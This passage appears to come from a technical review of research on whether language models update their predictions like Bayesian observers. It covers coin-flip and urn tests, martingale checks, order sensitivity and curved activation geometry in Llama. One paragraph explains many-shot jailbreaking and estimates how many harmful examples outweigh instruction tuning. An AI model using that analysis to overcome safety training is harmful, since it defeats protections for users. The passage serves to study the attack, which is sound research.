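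Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to knowledge of the ring, and checked this by repeating the comparison on only the tokens before the first change of state in each document, where there is no earlier state to learn from. The two networks performed equally well on these tokens, so the main network was not simply better at recognizing the eight directions.

The difference is still weak evidence that the network combines the ring's transition probabilities with the text as Bayes' rule prescribes. It comes from one network of each kind, and Jerpelea does not report how much R² varies between training runs. The control was also processing documents whose pattern of changes differed from that in its training data. A more direct test would be to calculate a second posterior for the same documents, assuming the state jumps at random, and check which posterior each network's activations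 match better. Wurgaft and colleagues compared predictions with two reference models in this way.

### Two rings

Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranges the eight states themselves in a ring, as language models arrange the months. To test this, Jerpelea averaged the activations over all the tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring in the correct order, but those from the unsteered control did not.

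This ring could be an artefact. Just after the state changes from 2 to 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Suppose the network represents the eight states in unrelated directions, but a fifth of the tokens in each state still carry the pattern of the previous state. The average for state 3 would then be 80% state 3, 10% state 2 and 10% state 4. Each average would overlap most with those of its neighbors, and the overlap would depend only on distance around the ring. The same symmetry puts the months in a circle, so a ring would appear even though the network had not arranged the states in one.

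Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages from tokens before the first change of state, when no earlier state could leave traces. The ring disappeared from the two main directions. Jerpelea then searched for any plane in which the averages followed a circle in the right order, by fitting

average for state i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where u and v are directions in the residual stream. At layer 11, the fitted circle explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages. This figure is not impressive by itself, because the share averaged over all possible orders is always 2/7, or about 29%.

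The comparison between orders is more convincing. Eight states can be arranged around a ring in 2,520 ways, and Jerpelea fitted the circle to each. The true order explained the most variation. If the order were unrelated to the activations, the chance of this would be 1 in 2,520, or about 1 in 200 after allowing for a search through all 12 layers for the best result. For both controls, the true order ranked near the middle. The main network had therefore learned something about the order of the states from how they followed each other in the text.

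It is less clear whether the network represents the states in a ring, separately from its beliefs about them. An ideal observer doesn't know when the first change will happen. If it is certain of state 3, it gives states 2 and 4 a probability of 0.025 each at the next step and the other five states zero. Its average belief during state 3 therefore puts more probability on states 2 and 4 than on the other five, even before any change has occurred. A network that represented only these beliefs could produce a faint ring in the averages. Jerpelea did not alter the activations to test whether the network uses the ring, and describes this part of the evidence as correlational.

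The experiment used one teacher, one set of directions and one kind of ring. Jerpelea suggests next finding a natural latent variable, perhaps one related to syntax, using a model's training text to estimate how it changes, and predicting its geometry in a model such as OLMo. Researchers would then have to choose the variable and estimate its values without labels, and planting a variable avoids both problems.

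## Tests of Bayesian behaviour in pretrained language models

Researchers can test a language model trained on ordinary text without having to model English themselves by putting artificial data in the prompt. They give the model a list of coin flips or random numbers and compare its predictions for the next item with those of an ideal observer, which has to describe only the prompt. But the language model's expectations about coins and numbers come from its training text, so the researchers don't know which prior it applies to the data, even though they know how they produced the data.

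### A prediction that should not drift

One test works without knowing the prior, provided that the order of the observations carries no information, as with the urns. The next ball may change an ideal observer's prediction, but the average change must be zero. After two reds, the ideal observer gives red a probability of 0.738. Another red would raise this to 0.775 and a blue would lower it to 0.635, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is

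0.738 × 0.775 + 0.262 × 0.635 ≈ 0.738

A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale. In general, the martingale property requires that

P(the next observation is z | data so far) = P(the k-th observation from now is z | data so far)

for every outcome z and every k. To check it, a researcher samples many continuations from the language model, as in predictive Monte Carlo, and compares the simulated values at early and late positions. Every prior over urns satisfies the equation, so a clear failure counts against all of them at once. Passing proves less. A predictor that always gave red a probability of 0.738 would pass without ever learning anything from the draws.

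### The first challenge

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports this test on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It gives the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model's predictions drift as it processes its own simulated patients, the drug's estimated effect depends on how many the model has already simulated.

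Two checks tested whether a language model's simulated values were consistent with Bayesian behaviour. The first compared the average value at different positions. The second tested whether the relationship between two values depended on how far apart their positions were, which it shouldn't if the model is Bayesian. A model failed a check if its result fell outside the range that a Bayesian reference model produced under the same sampling procedure.

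| Data in the prompt | Simulated continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 25 flips | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed on two of three coins |
| 50 coin flips | 100 flips | Failures were frequent |
| 100 numbers from a normal distribution | 50 numbers | All the models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 patients described in words | 40 patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

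A further test measured how much the continuations of a coin-flip prompt varied. If a model is Bayesian, this variation should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, because more flips leave less uncertainty about the coin. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but closer to the expected rate for Mistral and the larger GPT-3. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

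The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. A model with a 1% chance of straying from the correct calculation at each flip has a 22% chance of straying at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues make this argument themselves and mostly test short continuations for that reason. The failures on normally distributed data are stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also undergone instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on coin flips.

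### The cost of depending on order

An ideal Bayesian observer who regards order as irrelevant must make the same prediction after "red, blue" as after "blue, red", but language models often make different ones. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction and ask how much it increases log loss. They prove that a model's average divergence from the ideal observer has two parts: the divergence that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orders, and the additional divergence from using a single order.

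In the urn game, the ideal observer gives red a probability of 0.516 after one red and one blue ball, in either order. A network that gave 0.42 after one order and 0.62 after the other would be plainly inconsistent. Yet its expected log loss on the next ball would be only about 0.02 nats higher than the ideal observer's, and almost all of that difference would come from its sensitivity to order.

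Chlon and colleagues measured the excess loss of two Qwen2.5 models after 256 random draws, with a small adjustment to keep probabilities away from zero. With two possible symbols, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively. These figures are low, but after so many draws, counting frequencies gives nearly the same predictions as Bayes' rule.

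Short prompts are more informative. After four draws from four symbols, the smaller model's predictions, averaged over the order of the draws, were far closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, which give unseen symbols no probability. However, they were about as close to the predictions of a rule that adds one to every count, as the generalizing predictor for urns does. That rule is also Bayesian, so the comparison cannot show whether the model represents a posterior or just uses adjusted counts.

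The dependence on order comes largely from the information transformers receive about each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues reset the positions at the start of every example, the variation caused by order fell by a factor of 21, and the loss rose by only 0.02 nats. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Models therefore need position information to handle ordinary text, even though it makes them inconsistent on coin flips.

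They also tested whether the model uses its counts. At two late layers, they found a small set of directions related to the counts and copied the activations along those directions from one prompt into another with different counts. This reproduced 85% to 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying along random directions had almost no effect. This is better evidence than a probe that the model uses the counts, although activations so late in the network may already contain the prediction itself.

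Sensitivity to order can noticeably increase a model's loss. In question answering with several pieces of evidence, averaging over orders of the evidence reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift in a more typical use of language models. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and read the probability of each option directly. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers already in the prompt removed most of the drift.

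Kim and colleagues note that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Settling might also come from copying. If each new answer repeated a randomly chosen earlier one, the process would work like Pólya's urn, where the average prediction never drifts. The model's earlier answers contain no new evidence about the question, so this stability wouldn't show that the model had a coherent belief about the correct option.

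### Biased priors and short memories

Coin flips make it easier to separate a model's prior from its updating. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested favored heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Example flips changed the predictions much more than stating the bias did, and the changes roughly followed Bayes' rule.

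They then used sequences of 100 flips in which the coin changed halfway, from 75% heads to 25%. An observer who assumes a single coin adapts slowly to this. The models adapted faster, so Gupta and colleagues fitted an observer that multiplies its old counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip:

heads ← γ × heads + 1 if the flip is heads, or + 0 if it is tails

It updates its count of tails in the same way, and its prediction is heads / (heads + tails). With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller γ, the total weight of the evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ) flips.

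| Model | Fitted γ | Weight of the evidence, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount. That description fits the instruction-tuned Mistral, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma the latest flip has 69% of the weight. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found similar discounting with dice and normally distributed numbers. Both groups fitted γ to sequences that contained a change, so their results don't show how much the models discount earlier observations when nothing changes.

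In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used coins whose bias stays fixed. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 flips each. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the reference answer is 0.745. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' were often too extreme.

The wording of the task may explain some of the extreme predictions. The task was to predict the next flip by choosing an option, and heads is the best single guess for any coin that favors heads. A model trained to choose the best answer might therefore give "heads" a probability near 1 even if its estimate of the coin's bias is less extreme. The smaller models could also make visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived in one message instead of one per turn.

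In another task, the models received a user's ratings of 50 items, identified which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of one more item. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. Some gap between the models and the ideal observer was inevitable because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the ideal observer used the full distributions.

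Long interactions may make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that language models' belief updates in games with hidden information were approximately Bayesian at first but deteriorated as play continued. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

The models in the coin experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. Tests like these need token probabilities, so researchers have mostly run them on models with public weights.

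### Scaling laws for examples in a prompt

Bayes' rule also predicts how quickly performance should improve as a prompt includes more examples. After n red balls in a row, the ideal observer of the two urns gives red a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8^(n+1) + 0.5 × 0.3^(n+1)) / (0.5 × 0.8^n + 0.5 × 0.3^n)

This is 0.738 after two reds and levels off at 0.8. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this formula into a general law by replacing urns with tasks and balls with examples. They fit each task's prior and the probability of an example under that task. They multiply n by a fitted constant because one example may provide more or less evidence than a single update.

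Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small transformers trained on artificial documents like those of Xie and colleagues. All the tasks were equally common in training, so the fitted priors should have been roughly equal, and they were. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.049, while three formulas with no Bayesian basis had errors between 0.062 and 0.114.

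This advantage did not carry over to seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters. When fitted to all the data, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, and the other laws had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

They also used the law to study many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model continues the pattern. Their fits suggest that instruction tuning lowers Llama 3.1 8B's prior for harmful behavior but doesn't stop the posterior from approaching 1. If each example doubles the odds of a harmful task, seven examples make that task more likely than not when the prior is 1%. Cutting the prior to 0.01% only raises the number to 14. This explanation is plausible, but since other curves fit equally well, the fitted "prior"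 may not correspond to anything inside the model.

### Curved surfaces in Llama's activations

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied activations as well as predictions. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the true distribution. A histogram of 100 numbers would still be ragged, so Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the predictions form a smooth bell curve partly because the model has a prior that favors normal distributions.

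When the mean varied and the spread stayed at 100, the average activations lay along a curve. Varying the spread produced another curve, and varying both produced a surface that was not simply the sum of the two. A linear probe distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means farther along the curve. Looking for a single direction that encodes the mean would therefore be misleading.

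The curvature also affects attempts to steer the model by altering its activations. Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift predictions centered on 300 toward 700. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the predicted distribution became far too wide by the time its mean reached 500. When they followed the curve, the spread stayed close to 100. A version that used probes instead of average activations also worked, but only between about 300 and 500.

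Averaging the log-probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100 gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. Steering in a straight line would therefore work if the final activations encoded the exact log-probabilities linearly, so a normal distribution doesn't by itself require a curved representation. Straight-line steering may have failed because of errors in the tails of Llama's predictions, which training on log loss hardly penalizes, or because of the normalization step before the output. Sarfati and colleagues steered the last layer's activations, so the experiment shows how Llama's predictions are arranged but not whether earlier layers calculate with a mean and a spread.

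They also changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. Llama's predicted mean soon reached 700. Its predicted spread first widened, then returned to about 100 after roughly 300 tokens. An ideal observer that assumes the distribution never changes would average all the numbers, so its predicted mean would be only 336 after 100 numbers from the new distribution and 500 after 1,000.

### A wrong prior or no Bayesian inference

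Llama makes a large error compared with that observer, but the observer's assumption is false in this experiment. Another observer might know both distributions and think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch at each number. Because 700 is about 3,000 times as probable under the second distribution as under the first, seeing it once would raise this observer's probability of a switch to about 75%, and seeing it again would make a switch nearly certain. Llama should take longer because it has to work out the new mean, but a prior that allows for change would produce quick adaptation with a temporary increase in uncertainty.

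Such a prior makes sense for a model trained on ordinary text, which often changes subject, but it makes predictions worse when the source is constant. For a coin with a fixed bias, an observer using the γ of 0.88 fitted to Llama 3.1 8B would lose about 0.03 nats per flip in the long run, while an observer who counted every flip equally would lose about 0.005 after 100 flips. Fast adaptation is therefore reasonable unless the prompt guarantees a constant source.

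Another experiment is evidence for a sensible prior. When the numbers alternated between two distributions every 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted faster at later switches than at early ones. An observer that learned the pattern of switches would also speed up, whereas one with a fixed γ would adapt at the same speed every time. However, Sarfati and colleagues compared Llama only with the observer that assumes no change, so it is unclear whether Llama adapts at the best possible speed.

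The martingale test has a similar problem. Falck and colleagues showed that the choice of prior over coins hardly matters for the reference model, but all of those priors assume that the order of the flips is irrelevant. An ideal observer of the Zero-One-Random process would fail the test, because after seeing 0 and then 1 it gives the next two symbols different probabilities of being 0. A language model might fail for a similar reason, if it allows for patterns in the flips or for the list to end and other text to begin. The drug company's simulated patients would be unreliable whatever the reason for the failure.

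If researchers allow any prior, no language model can fail a test of Bayesian behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every sequence, and treating this distribution as the prior makes its predictions Bayesian by definition. This makes the flexible-prior objection from psychology especially relevant to pretrained models. Each test must therefore assume a limited family of priors, and a failure could mean either that the model doesn't follow Bayes' rule or that its prior lies outside that family.

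To narrow down the possibilities, researchers could use Llama's response to a single switch to estimate its prior on how often the source changes, then use that estimate to predict its responses to sequences with no switches and with many. Some failures are also hard to attribute to a prior. In BayesBench, the smaller models' responses depend on whether the flips arrive in one message or several. This looks like an error in inference, because the number of messages gives no information about the coin.

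### A search for beliefs about ordinary text

Finding beliefs about the hidden variables of ordinary text is harder. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for the triangles of beliefs that researchers had found in networks trained on hidden Markov models, and for their equivalents with more corners. Levinson took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, grouped those with related directions, and fitted a shape to each group's activations. On an artificial task with five known processes, this recovered all five sets of beliefs, though with an average R² of only 0.61.

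The method produced 13 candidate clusters in Gemma. For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random and kept the three "null" clusters that passed the same geometric screening. The main test was whether an activation's position within the shape predicted Gemma's next-token probabilities better than any single feature in the cluster did. Levinson ran this test separately on activations near the corners and on those in the interior. Three candidates passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two of these passed both tests, so five candidates passed at least one.

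The paper's abstract and main text state that no null cluster passed either version, but a table caption states that one passed in the interior. The caption is probably a mistake, because no null cluster in the table has a p-value below 0.97.

Even so, three null clusters, whose features were grouped at random, are too few for a convincing comparison. If null clusters were as likely to pass as the others, there would still be a 29% chance that none of them was among the five of 16 clusters that passed. The test also somewhat favors the shape, because a position in a triangle consists of two numbers and a single feature provides only one. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be fairer.

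Levinson also steered Gemma toward different corners and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched each corner's description. The eight candidates with descriptions clear enough to test scored between 0.118 and 0.419. The null clusters scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and only the best candidate scored higher than every null cluster.

That candidate seems to distinguish first-, second- and third-person writing, and is the only one of the five that also had a steering score. But its second-person corner was barely recognizable even in unsteered text, and it passed the predictive test only near the corners. In the interior, where a belief would be divided between states, the best single feature predicted Gemma's output better than the position in the triangle did. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. Nobody has calculated the correct probabilities for grammatical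 person in these texts, so there is no posterior to compare the positions with.
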